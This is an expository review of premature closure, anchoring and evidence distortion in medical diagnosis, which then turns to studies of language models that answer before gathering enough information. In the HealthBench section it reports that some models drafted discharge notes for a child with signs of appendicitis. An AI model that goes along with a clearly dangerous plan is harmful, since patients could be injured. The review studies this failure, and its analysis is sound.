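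The doctor can wait for the first result before ordering the second test. If the first is negative, a positive second test cannot make an embolism the more likely diagnosis, so the second is needed only when the first is positive, which happens in 42% of patients. This plan uses an average of 1.42 tests per patient and is worthwhile if a test costs less than about 6.3. But a doctor who considers one test at a time never orders the first.

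*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) calls this one-step reasoning myopic. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) describes it as deciding whether one more measurement is worthwhile or it is better to diagnose now. Designers of medical software used the one-step rule because the alternative is to compare every possible sequence of tests, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests. Heckerman and colleagues proposed a compromise for cases where no single test is worth its cost. The program ranks the tests by their individual value, then checks whether the best two together, the best three together and so on are worth their combined cost.

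It is less clear how much harm the one-step rule does in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which the rule did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease. The rule fails in the example because no single test result can change the diagnosis, but one could if the penalties for mistakes were different. Suppose missing an embolism carries a penalty of 300 and the opposite mistake still carries a penalty of 100. The doctor should diagnose an embolism whenever its probability is above 25%. One positive test raises the probability to 43%, so even a doctor who looks only one step ahead will order the test.

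A doctor can stop testing too soon without distorting the evidence. The doctor in the example has every probability right and would interpret each result correctly, and the only mistake is to value the tests one at a time. The example doesn't show that actual doctors stop early for this reason.

### When stopping early is right

Doctors' first ideas are often good. Gruppen, Woolliscroft and Wolf (1988), in *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter*, examined 119 primary care visits. In 78% of them, the physician thought of the correct diagnosis from the patient's main complaint alone, and in another 16% from the history. Physical examinations and quick laboratory tests rarely produced the correct idea and were more useful for ruling out alternatives.

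A physician who thinks of the correct diagnosis may have several others in mind too, so the 78% does not mean that doctors could end most consultations after one sentence. But once the correct diagnosis is on the list, the only remaining work is to rule out the others, and the value of doing so depends on how likely or dangerous they are.

If the probability of pneumonia in the worked example is 95% instead of 80%, the odds of an embolism start at 1 to 19. Two positive tests raise them only to 9 to 19, so even two tests could not change the diagnosis. Three tests of the same kind could, but they would reduce the expected loss only from 5 to about 3.9. Unless the tests were almost free, the doctor would be right to stop at once. Some patients would still have an embolism, and a reviewer who looked only at those patients would see a doctor who ordered no tests and got the diagnosis wrong.

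Tests can also do harm or tell the doctor nothing useful. In *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013), doctors ordered a head CT scan and then an MRI for a 44-year-old man with two days of headache and trouble finding words. Newman-Toker thinks the CT scan was probably a mistake, because the doctors would have needed the more detailed MRI whatever the CT scan showed. A doctor who asked "could this result change what I do next?" would rightly have skipped the CT scan, even when planning several steps ahead.

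The same patient shows how a reasonable decision to stop searching for a diagnosis can become a bad one. A biopsy suggested vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and his doctors treated him with steroids and another drug. Newman-Toker considers vasculitis a sensible working diagnosis. The man felt better, but successive MRI scans showed his brain lesions growing. In his medical notes, the provisional diagnosis gradually became a certain one. Four months after he first fell ill, a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

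The doctors had treated his improvement as confirmation of their diagnosis, but steroids relieve the symptoms of many conditions, including the swelling around a brain tumour. An improvement that would be expected with both diseases is weak evidence for either. The growing lesions were much better evidence and should have led the doctors to reconsider.

### Reviews of real errors

The claim that premature closure is a leading cause of misdiagnosis comes largely from one review. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, collected 100 diagnostic errors from autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 of those patients died. They reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that contributed to each error.

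Of the 100 errors, seven were nobody's fault. In the other 93, Graber and colleagues found 548 contributing factors, almost six per case. Faults in the system, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65% of the errors, and faults in thinking contributed to 74%. The most common single cause was premature closure, which they defined as failing to go on considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

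That definition fits nearly every wrong diagnosis that a doctor accepts, because a doctor who accepts a diagnosis has stopped considering alternatives. The review also had no comparison group of correct diagnoses, so it can't show whether stopping made an error more likely. If doctors usually stop at the first diagnosis that fits, they will have done so in most of their correct diagnoses too. Its cases were unusual as well. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025) note in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* that early research relied on errors that hospitals already knew about, which tended to be more harmful.

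Marx and colleagues avoided the problem of unusual cases by taking hospital patients in random order. Two doctors reviewed the records of 347 people admitted to five Swiss hospitals in 2022 and concluded that 52 of them (15%) had suffered at least one diagnostic error. In 40 of the 52, the treating doctors had considered the correct diagnosis late or never, and in 31 they had ordered necessary tests late or never. Premature closure could explain these figures, but so could doctors not knowing enough to think of the disease.

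### Hindsight and the naming of biases

The most damaging evidence against such reviews comes from an experiment on reviewers. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and tick, on a list, the cognitive biases they saw in each doctor's work. The physicians were well qualified for this, as they were recruited from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. Half of the cases ended in a way that implied the doctor's diagnosis was right, and the other half implied it was wrong.

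The physicians named an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis was right and 3.45 when it was wrong. They named each bias 73% to 125% more often when the diagnosis was wrong. The outcome could not have affected how well the doctor had reasoned beforehand, so the physicians were judging the reasoning by the outcome.

The physicians also agreed with one another hardly more often than chance would produce. Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa for the individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. If two physicians each ticked a given bias in a random half of the cases, they would agree 50% of the time, and a kappa of 0.044 would raise that to about 52%.

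Graber and colleagues reviewed only cases known to be errors, the condition under which reviewers in Zwaan's experiment found twice as many biases. The same doubt applies to single case reports, including those about the woman with "heart failure" and the runner with leukaemia. Other experts might have named different biases in either case.

The cases in Zwaan's experiment were deliberately ambiguous, and obvious ones might have produced more agreement. The biases on such lists also overlap, so two readers who notice the same lapse may label it differently, one as "anchoring" and the other as "premature closure". Agreement close to zero still makes a count of biases from a retrospective review poor evidence of how often they cause errors, though it doesn't prove that doctors have no biases.

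One way around the problem is to define a bias by what a person does, before anyone looks at the outcome. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* describes software that recorded each step as pathologists worked through cases. It counted anchoring when a pathologist entered a diagnosis, then entered findings that did not support it, and left the diagnosis unchanged. People can dispute whether that rule captures anchoring, but anyone who applies it to the same record will get the same answer.

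### Experiments that vary what doctors see

Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, wrote four complex cases and gave them to 25 medical students, 25 residents and 25 faculty physicians in rounds of information. The first four rounds misled participants by pointing towards a shrinking set of diagnoses. From the fifth round onwards, the new information did not fit those diagnoses, which gave participants a chance to recover. They could ask for more rounds or stop.

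The faculty were not significantly more accurate than the students. People in all three groups did better if they kept more diagnoses on their list, asked for more rounds, and changed their leading diagnosis when later evidence counted against it.

The experiment can't establish that persistence in considering other diagnoses makes doctors more accurate, because Krupat and colleagues did not assign anyone to persist. Doctors who knew more about the correct disease could more easily have listed it and switched to it, so their knowledge could explain both their persistence and their accuracy. The early evidence was also misleading in every case. In a clinic where the first four findings usually point to the correct disease, a doctor who readily abandons the diagnosis they suggest might do worse.

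Experience may also affect whether physicians revise a first impression. Eva, Link and colleagues (2010), in *Swapping Horses Midstream*, showed 256 practising physicians a simulated patient with possible heart disease and asked for a first impression halfway through. Less experienced physicians were more likely to have changed their minds by the end. Neither the physicians' certainty halfway through nor the amount of further information they wanted made a difference. Experienced doctors may be more rigid, or they may have better reasons to stay with a first impression. Counting changes of mind doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because some changes are for the worse.

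In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe closure directly by timing 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates as they read 12 written cases. A striking detail that suggested the wrong disease came at the beginning of a case, at the end or not at all. For example, one patient with liver cirrhosis had once had an operation for prostate cancer, which would lead some readers to conclude that the cancer had returned. When the detail came at the beginning, students would be expected to read the rest of the case faster if they closed prematurely, but more slowly if they were torn between two diagnoses.

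| Distracting detail | Accuracy | Answers that followed the distraction | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.49 |
| At the beginning | 11% | 33% | 0.44 |
| At the end | 17% | 30% | 0.46 |

An early distraction reduced both accuracy and reading time, as we would expect from premature closure. Reading time with a late distraction did not differ reliably from reading time with no distraction. But it was about halfway between the times for an early distraction and for none, so the experiment gives little reason to think that early and late distractions affect reading time differently. The difference in accuracy between early and late distractions could also have been chance. The instructions also encouraged closure by telling the students to work as quickly as possible and saying that a first impression is often correct.

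Norman (2026) objects in a reply, *The stories the data can tell*, that a distracting detail is also evidence. The researchers knew it was misleading, but to the students it was one more fact about the patient. Even a program that applied the laws of probability perfectly would assign the wrong disease a higher probability after learning such a fact. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore result from good reasoning about facts chosen to mislead.

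Norman's argument also suggests that a better test of bias is whether the order of the facts affects the diagnosis. A perfect reasoner would reach the same probabilities in any order, but could reasonably change them because of the detail itself. By that standard, the accuracy results of Al Essa and colleagues are inconclusive. The faster reading is harder to interpret, because students may have stopped paying attention, which would be premature closure, or may have sensibly saved time on a case that already looked clear.

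The largest study, *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023), used real patients. It examined 108,019 visits to American emergency departments for veterans between 2011 and 2018 by patients who had previously been diagnosed with heart failure and arrived short of breath. Before a doctor saw each patient, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit, usually as something like "shortness of breath". In 4.1% of visits, the note also mentioned heart failure.

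Doctors tested 13.4% of patients for a pulmonary embolism when the note did not mention heart failure and 8.8% when it did. These figures are adjusted for age, medical history and other recorded risks, and they compare visits to the same doctor. When doctors did test, they did so about 15 minutes later if the note mentioned heart failure. Yet about the same share of patients turned out to have an embolism within 30 days, 1.1% without the mention and 1.2% with it. If mentioning heart failure was unrelated to the risk of an embolism, it should not have affected testing.

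Nurses wrote "heart failure" more often for patients who had more severe heart failure and fewer of the recorded risk factors for a clot, and the nurse or the patient may have known something that the records lacked. The patient may also have told the doctor the same thing, which could have influenced the doctor even without the note. The researchers acknowledge all this. Their main defence is that the two groups had equal rates of embolism after 30 days, but only about 4,400 visits (4.1%) had the mention, and about 1% of those patients, some 45, had an embolism. With so few cases, the true rate among patients with the mention could have been anywhere from about 0.2 percentage points lower than among the others to about 0.4 higher.

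The study by Ly and colleagues is still the best evidence from outside a laboratory that early information affects what doctors look for next. It measures anchoring through its effect on testing, but it doesn't show how often doctors were wrong to stop looking, because about 99% of the patients had no embolism and most of those who weren't tested didn't need a test. The researchers think anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

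### Bias or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about what premature closure explains. One group attributes most diagnostic errors to biases in fast, intuitive thinking. Another holds that doctors go wrong mainly because they lack the relevant knowledge, and that "bias" is a label for the result. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) make a strong version of the second claim in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, where they argue that errors come from a lack of access to the appropriate knowledge and not from faulty processing. The two views lead to different predictions.

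| | If biases cause most errors | If missing knowledge causes most errors |
|---|---|---|
| More experience | Makes little difference | Reduces errors |
| Time pressure and distraction | Increase errors by preventing a careful check | Make little difference to experts, who recall the answer quickly |
| Best remedy | Teach doctors to notice biases and slow down | Teach doctors about the diseases, especially how to tell similar ones apart |

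The evidence on experience is mixed. Krupat and colleagues found no reliable advantage for faculty over students, which is what the bias view predicts, but with 25 people in each group they could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Trials that hurried doctors or slowed them down also gave mixed results on the second prediction. On the third, Norman argues that there is little evidence that teaching doctors to recognise biases reduces their errors. This is evidence against one remedy more than against the bias view. Kahneman believes that intuitive errors are built into human thinking and hard to correct by training, so he would expect such courses to achieve little.

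Graber and colleagues' finding that inadequate knowledge was uncommon may support the bias view less than it seems to, because medical records are poor evidence of what a doctor doesn't know. A doctor who has never heard that a disease can cause knee pain writes the same note as one who knows it but doesn't think of it. Reviewers who see only the note may call both cases premature closure.

The worked example has the same ambiguity. Suppose a doctor wrongly believes that each test is positive in 60% of pneumonias, when the true figure is 30%. This doctor would calculate that two positive results raise the probability of an embolism only to 36%, so ordering one test or both would not seem worthwhile. The doctor considers both tests together and still stops immediately. An observer could not tell this behaviour from that of the doctor who knew the right figures but valued the tests one at a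 time.

The phrase "lack of access" makes the dispute harder to settle. If it covers knowledge that a doctor has but fails to recall, it also covers much of what other researchers call bias. The doctors who twice sent the runner home surely knew that leukaemia exists. They could be described as lacking access to that knowledge when they saw his knees or as closing too early on joint strain, and no record of the visit would show which description fits better.

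An experiment could make the dispute more concrete by first testing which doctors know the findings that distinguish two similar diseases, then giving all the doctors misleading cases. If those who know the findings still go wrong, missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. But Al Essa and colleagues report that, in their group's earlier work, biasing information had no effect on physicians who knew enough about the diseases, particularly the findings that tell them apart.

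This is the strongest evidence for the knowledge view, and it makes premature closure look more like a result of missing knowledge than a cause of error. It may apply less well to decisions about when to stop investigating. Written cases like those that Al Essa and colleagues used already include the decisive finding, so a reader who knows what it means only has to notice it. The runner's doctors had to order a blood count to get their decisive finding.

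## Language models that answer before they know enough

Like the runner's doctors, a language model may not be given the fact that would settle a question. It can ask for the fact, look it up, or abstain, which means declining to answer because it has too little information. To measure abstention, researchers need both questions a model should answer and questions it should not, because a model that declined everything would never answer too early.

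### Exam questions with no right option

Handler and colleagues made such a set from medical exams. They took 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on American licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools in several African countries. They removed the correct option from half of each sample, shuffled the altered and intact questions together, and told five models to choose the best option or abstain if none was appropriate.

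The models usually chose one of the wrong options on the altered questions. Handler and colleagues then repeated the test with a safety rule that required a model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

| Wrong option chosen when no option was right | MedQA | MedQA with safety rule | AfriMed-QA | AfriMed-QA with safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
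| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |

Grok 3 improved most, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. For the other four models, the rule cut false answers by about 18 percentage points on average and accuracy on intact questions by only 1 point. These models could evidently distinguish many of the altered questions from the intact ones, but their answers did not reflect the difference without the rule.

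Half of the questions in this test had no right option, far more than in a real exam. Suppose that avoiding a false answer is worth as much as keeping a right one, and that a share u of the questions is unanswerable. For those four models, the rule then gains 18u points and loses 1 − u points, so it breaks even when u is 1/19, or about 5%. Below that share, the rule does more harm than good, unless false answers are worse than missed right ones, as they often are in medicine.

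Removing the correct option takes away no information about the patient, so a good doctor could still work out the diagnosis and notice that it was not on the list. The test therefore measures whether a model will reject a faulty list, which is slightly different from noticing a gap in the evidence. Exams nearly always include a correct option, and the usual scoring rewards guessing, so learning from exams gives a model an incentive to pick something.

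### Patients who leave things out

Real patients often leave out details that a doctor would ask about. To see whether models ask for them, Handler and colleagues used 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. In 181 of them, physicians had judged that the model needed more context but saw no sign of danger. One person, for example, described recurring hand tremors. The models answered such questions without asking for more information between 73% (GPT-5.4) and 96% (DeepSeek R1) of the time.

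Another 180 questions also lacked context but described something that might be urgent, and the failure rate on these was only 5% to 36%. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but tend to overlook missing information when nothing seems alarming.

The two failure rates measure different behaviour, however. On a low-risk question, a model failed if it answered without asking for clarification. On an urgent one, it failed if it gave advice without appropriate escalation, such as sending the patient to emergency care. A model could pass the urgent questions by recognising an alarming symptom, without noticing that information was missing. The ordinary prompt also asked for a "clear, direct" response, which may have discouraged models from asking questions.

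A safety prompt told the models to recommend immediate care when a situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty when they lacked information. It lowered the failure rate on the full set of 861 questions from 21–45% to 16–38%. The models did not become more cautious on questions with enough context, where they asked for clarification or escalated about 3.5% of the time with either prompt. But the safety prompt never told them to ask the patient anything, so it was a weak test of whether they could.

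The models also failed on 59% to 91% of 191 queries that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers when given the ordinary prompt, and on 51% to 82% when given the safety prompt. One query was a request for notes discharging a 5-year-old with oral antibiotics, although the child had fever, pain in the lower right abdomen and three physical signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan under both prompts. The query already contained enough information to show that the plan was dangerous, so this looks more like excessive compliance than premature closure.

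Language models judged all the open-ended answers. The main figures come from the judgments of GPT-5.4, which was also one of the five models tested and had the lowest failure rate on the 861 questions. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well, with a kappa of 0.685. The physicians in Zwaan's experiment agreed far less, and hardly at all, on which biases they saw. The two models had an explicit rule for each type of question, which probably helped them agree, but they may also both miss errors that a physician would notice. The exam results don't have this problem, because checking whether a model chose an option doesn't require a judge.

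### Requesting tests one at a time

In the blood-cancer study by Braitsch and colleagues, the models had to request missing information themselves. Each of the 20 cases had three rounds: a first outpatient visit, the first week in hospital, and a final round in which genetic and molecular results became available. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 1.8 in the last, and several models made only one or two before committing to an answer.

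The third-round results mattered because treatment depends on the cancer's exact subtype. The best of the 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall for its diagnoses, alternative diagnoses and treatment plans, and the average was 56%.

Models that obtained more of the available information also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Braitsch and colleagues did not assign any model to request more, so the correlation doesn't prove that extra requests would have helped. A stronger model may be better at both choosing tests and interpreting the results.

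A model that searches more doesn't always answer better. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, that could delegate web searches and other jobs to helper models. Letting the main model reason before acting cut its average tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1. Its success rate on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require such tools, rose from 12.7% to 23.0%. The model often settled on a plausible guess without looking it up when it didn't reason first, and when it did, it sometimes argued its way to an answer that it should have checked.

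Braitsch and colleagues name anchoring, premature closure and a tendency to stop at the first plausible explanation as the dominant failures, but the evidence for these labels is thin. Another language model read 1,008 of the models' reasoning records and found errors in only 89 (8.8%). Its list of possible errors left out incomplete investigation because the benchmark measured that separately. The drop in requests is better evidence of early stopping than the labels are.

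The evidence for anchoring is also weaker than it first appears. Of 323 diagnoses that were not fully correct in the first round, 212 were still not fully correct in the third. But the standard rose between rounds, and a model that correctly named the disease could lose marks for missing its subtype. Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6%. The models corrected some early mistakes but often failed to make a roughly correct diagnosis precise.

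### Patients with more than one illness

Finding one disease can also lead a doctor to miss a second. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on simulated patients with one to four conditions. Each model played the doctor and could ask up to 20 questions. The researchers told it that the patient might have several diseases and that it should keep investigating after finding one. Even so, no model named exactly the right set of conditions in more than 10% of consultations.

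To test for anchoring, the researchers created 195 patients who each had two equally severe conditions. They ran each consultation twice, opening the first with three findings from one condition and the second with three from the other. GPT-5.6 named the condition that opened the consultation 65% of the time and the other one 32% of the time. It named both in only 17% of consultations. Gemma-4, a smaller model, showed a weaker effect, at 58% and 41%.

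Each condition came first in one of the two consultations, so the difference can't be due to one disease being easier to recognise. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since the model was given three findings of the first condition and had to ask for any evidence that pointed only to the second. But it had 20 questions with which to gather that evidence.

In the benchmark's ordinary consultations, GPT-5.6 typically stopped after about seven questions, though it could have asked more. To test whether it was stopping too soon, Kesmen and colleagues made it continue to 20. By then, it listed an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four. Most of the diagnoses it added along the way were wrong, and its lists matched the true ones no better than they had at the point where it would first have stopped.

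Another experiment, using seven respiratory diseases and a fixed list of 49 questions, shows at which stage the second diagnosis was missed. For comparison, the researchers trained a decision tree, a simple program that picks each question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. They then gave the answers each questioner had collected to GPT-5.6 and to a simple statistical classifier. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 and the classifier each named both diseases and no others in patients who had two.

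| Source of the information | GPT-5.6 reads it | Classifier reads it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's own questions | 14% | 46% |
| The decision tree's questions | 23% | 73% |
| The patient's full record | 26% | 79% |

GPT-5.6 asked poorer questions than the decision tree, since both readers did better with the answers the tree collected. It also made poor use of the answers, doing much worse than the classifier with identical information. Stopping early cannot explain either result, because GPT-5.6 used all 20 questions in 334 of the 336 consultations in this experiment. The tree needed an average of 7.5 questions for patients with two diseases.

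The classifier had an advantage over doctors because it learned from thousands of artificial patients produced by the same program as the test cases. Its score shows that the record contained enough information to identify the diseases, but a human expert might not reach 79% either, and the study tested no doctors.

The researchers also switched off GPT-5.6's reasoning, partly to save money and partly because earlier work had found that reasoning did not help in long conversations. That work tested two reasoning models from 2025, so GPT-5.6 might do better with its reasoning on.

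Models also differ in whether they mainly struggle to get information or to use it. For patients with a single condition, Gemini-3.8-Flash gave exactly the right answer 76% of the time when it had the full record but only 22% of the time when it had to ask questions, so its main difficulty was getting the information. GPT-5.6 had more trouble using the information. It scored 30% with the full record and 27% when it had to ask questions, partly because it often added diagnoses that the patient did not have.

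### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Before these studies, researchers had seen models answer too early on tasks outside medicine. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for each of 600 tasks, including programming and arithmetic problems, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the user asks how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs he wants, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

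Fifteen models performed an average of 39% worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction into pieces did little harm. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

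Models often proposed a complete solution before they had all the necessary information. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, they scored an average of 30.9 out of 100 when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they made it in the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so differences between the tasks may explain part of this gap.

The scoring did not penalize early attempts. The conversation continued until the model answered correctly, so a wrong guess could lower the score only by affecting later answers. There is some evidence that the earlier conversation did hurt later answers. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91 when it received all the information in one message and 59 when it received the information piece by piece. When the user then repeated all the information in a final message, the score rose only to 77.

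Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, and all of them still did worse when the information came in pieces. The losses ranged from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B, on a 100-point scale. Differences in the set-up must explain part of why these losses look smaller than those in the original study, because GPT-4o took both tests and lost an average of about 28 points in the first and 19 in the second. The smaller losses therefore don't show that newer models have improved. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar loss in question answering, whether or not the models could search a collection of documents.

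Laban and colleagues suggested that models rely too much on their own early answers. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing all of a model's replies except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and having it write the final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss. They rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by 13 points on programming tasks, where the earlier drafts had presumably been useful.

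On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the blanking turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Chance probably explains some of these changes, because repeating the same edit did not always give the same result. A model's early answers can clearly mislead it, but on average they account for only a small part of its loss in performance.

### One failure or several

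These results could have at least three causes. A model may have a poor stopping rule, so that it detects that something is missing but stops searching before finding it. It may have a tendency, perhaps learned from exams, to answer even when it has detected a problem. Or it may not detect that anything is missing.

The exam results fit the habit explanation best. If the models could not tell the altered questions from the intact ones, a rule that made them abstain more often would have prevented about as many right answers as wrong ones. For four of the five models, it prevented far fewer right answers than wrong ones. But even with the rule, those four chose a wrong option on 42% to 65% of the altered MedQA questions. They may not have noticed anything wrong with these questions, or the rule may have been too weak to overcome the habit.

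A poor stopping rule might explain the drop in requests in the final round of the blood-cancer cases, but not why GPT-5.6 gained nothing from extra questions about patients with several illnesses. The point at which models stop can also depend on trivial details. Kesmen and colleagues at first showed the number of questions asked so far in the model's opening instructions, and four of the models typically stopped after 8 to 14 questions. When they moved the count to after each of the patient's answers, the same models asked 17 to 20. A model that stopped when it judged it had enough evidence should not be so sensitive to where the count appears.

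A better experiment would start with cases that a model diagnoses correctly when it has all the facts, so that a lack of medical knowledge can't explain its errors. Researchers would then remove one decisive finding from each case. In one conversation, they would ask the model whether it has enough information and what else it needs. In a separate conversation, they would ask for a diagnosis and let the model request more information first.

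| When asked whether the information is enough | When asked for a diagnosis | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Says that it is | Answers at once | Does not notice the gap |
| Names the missing finding | Answers at once | Habit of answering |
| Names the missing finding | Asks about other things, then stops before reaching it | Poor stopping rule |
| Names the missing finding | Obtains it and still gives the wrong diagnosis | Misreads the evidence |

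The researchers would also need to include the complete cases, to catch a model that always says it needs more information. Asking about missing information might itself make a model notice a gap it would otherwise have overlooked. To check whether the model had already noticed the gap, the researchers could announce a heavy penalty for wrong diagnoses without mentioning that anything might be missing. A model that had noticed the gap but answered out of habit should now ask for the missing finding. A model that had not noticed it might become more cautious, but it would be just as cautious about the complete cases.

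The same model may well fail in more than one way. In the respiratory experiment, GPT-5.6 used nearly all of its questions but chose them poorly. Even when given the full record, it named exactly the right pair of diseases for only about a quarter of the patients who had two. Better decisions about when to ask or abstain would not fix that.

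## How evidence is read once an answer is settled

A person or a model can keep gathering evidence, as GPT-5.6 did in the respiratory experiment, and still misread it. One such error is evidence distortion, which is reading new evidence as favouring the answer one already leans towards.

When a doctor closes prematurely and never orders a chest scan, another test might correct the diagnosis. But a doctor who distorts evidence orders the scan and reads its faint shadows as one more sign of heart failure, so another test can make that doctor even more confident.

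Suppose a doctor thinks diagnosis A is 60% likely and diagnosis B 40%, and then receives ten findings that are equally common in both diseases. The probability of A should stay at 60%. If the doctor reads each finding as 1.2 times as likely under A, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 9.3 to 1, and the doctor becomes 90% sure of A even though the findings favor neither diagnosis. Oskamp's readers also became much more confident but hardly more accurate as they learned more about Joseph Kidd. Distortion is one possible reason, although the experiment did not measure it.

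A strong opinion can distort how people read evidence by changing how much a finding counts. Remaining confident doesn't prove distortion, since someone who is 95% sure of an answer should still be fairly sure after one contrary finding. Giving a finding less weight is also sometimes justified. A doctor who gets an impossible blood result for a healthy patient, for example, is right to suspect that the laboratory mixed up the samples. Researchers therefore have to show that people misjudge evidence they have no reason to doubt.

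### Rating the evidence one item at a time

J. Edward Russo and colleagues developed the usual method for measuring how much a preference distorts the reading of evidence. Someone choosing between two apartments might read about the kitchens, rate which apartment the description favours, and say which apartment is now ahead before reading about the next feature. A control group rates the same descriptions without making a choice. If people who already prefer apartment A rate the kitchen description as more favourable to A than the control group does, the difference measures the distortion.

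Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found that people who started with a preference distorted new information in its favour. People with no initial preference did the same as soon as one option moved ahead. People also distort information after a decision, to justify what they chose, but *Predecisional distortion of product information* reports that the distortion before a decision was roughly twice as large, and that it occurred even when nobody had to choose.

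These small shifts can change the final choice. DeKay (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion*, reviews experiments in which everyone eventually saw the same information but in different orders, which is the test of bias that Norman's argument suggested for medical cases. The order typically moved the share choosing a given option by 20 to 30 percentage points. Paying people to be accurate did not remove the distortion. In one experiment, people choosing between two apartments read even identical features, such as "tasteful, newly renovated interiors" in both, as favouring the apartment that was ahead.

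DeKay explains the effect with a network in which someone's overall opinion of an option and their ratings of its features influence each other. For example, a good kitchen raises someone's opinion of an apartment, and that higher opinion raises their rating of the kitchen.

People can look at evidence on both sides and still judge it one-sidedly. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three experiments in which participants showed no tendency to seek favourable information before a choice and described their own searches as balanced. But they evaluated what they found in favour of the option they preferred, both before and after choosing.

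Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians’ Diagnostic Judgments*, tested whether doctors do this too. They gave 102 physicians three cases with two possible diagnoses each, such as diabetes or depression in a patient with fatigue. Each case opened with findings that favoured one diagnosis. The physicians then rated a series of findings that favoured neither. Another 36 physicians rated the same neutral findings in random order and outside the cases, so they had no leading diagnosis. The 102 physicians distorted the neutral findings towards the diagnosis that was leading, and the effect was statistically reliable.

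A later experiment measured the effect in 139 British family doctors, using the same cases. Doctors rated each finding twice on an 11-point scale, once for each diagnosis. They underrated its support for the diagnosis they currently thought less likely by about one point, but did not reliably overrate its support for the leading one. Ratings in the control group had a standard deviation of about two points, so the distortion was roughly half as large as ordinary disagreement between doctors. DeKay reports one suggested explanation, that medical training teaches doctors to rule out competing diagnoses.

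Despite this distortion, early findings did not have more influence than later ones on the doctors' final judgements. In one of the physician experiments the order of the findings made no difference, and in the other the later findings had more influence. DeKay suspects the method is responsible. The doctors answered a single question about the three opening findings together, but six or nine questions about the three contrary findings that followed, which may have given the later findings extra weight. Doctors can evidently distort evidence and still change their minds when they have to consider strong contrary findings one at a time.

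### Finding the point where the answer stops changing

A language model, too, interprets new evidence in light of its earlier conclusions, because those conclusions are part of the text it uses to generate each new token. To study this, researchers first need to know when the model has reached a conclusion.

One way to find a model's commitment point is to cut its chain of thought after the first sentence and make it answer immediately, then repeat this after each later sentence. Suppose a chain of ten sentences gives forced answers of 12, 12, 15 and then 18 seven times. The commitment point is the fourth sentence, because the answer stays the same from there on.

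Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used this method on three open models working on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They recorded the model's confidence in each forced answer and placed the commitment point at the sentence where confidence rose most. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, that rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so most answers settled in a single step.

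Google's gemma-4-26B often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the remaining text looked like doubt or checking, but it had little effect on the answer. Ozaki and colleagues likewise found that the word "wait" can accompany high confidence.

Scalena and colleagues also changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems, either before or after the commitment point, and had the model answer again.

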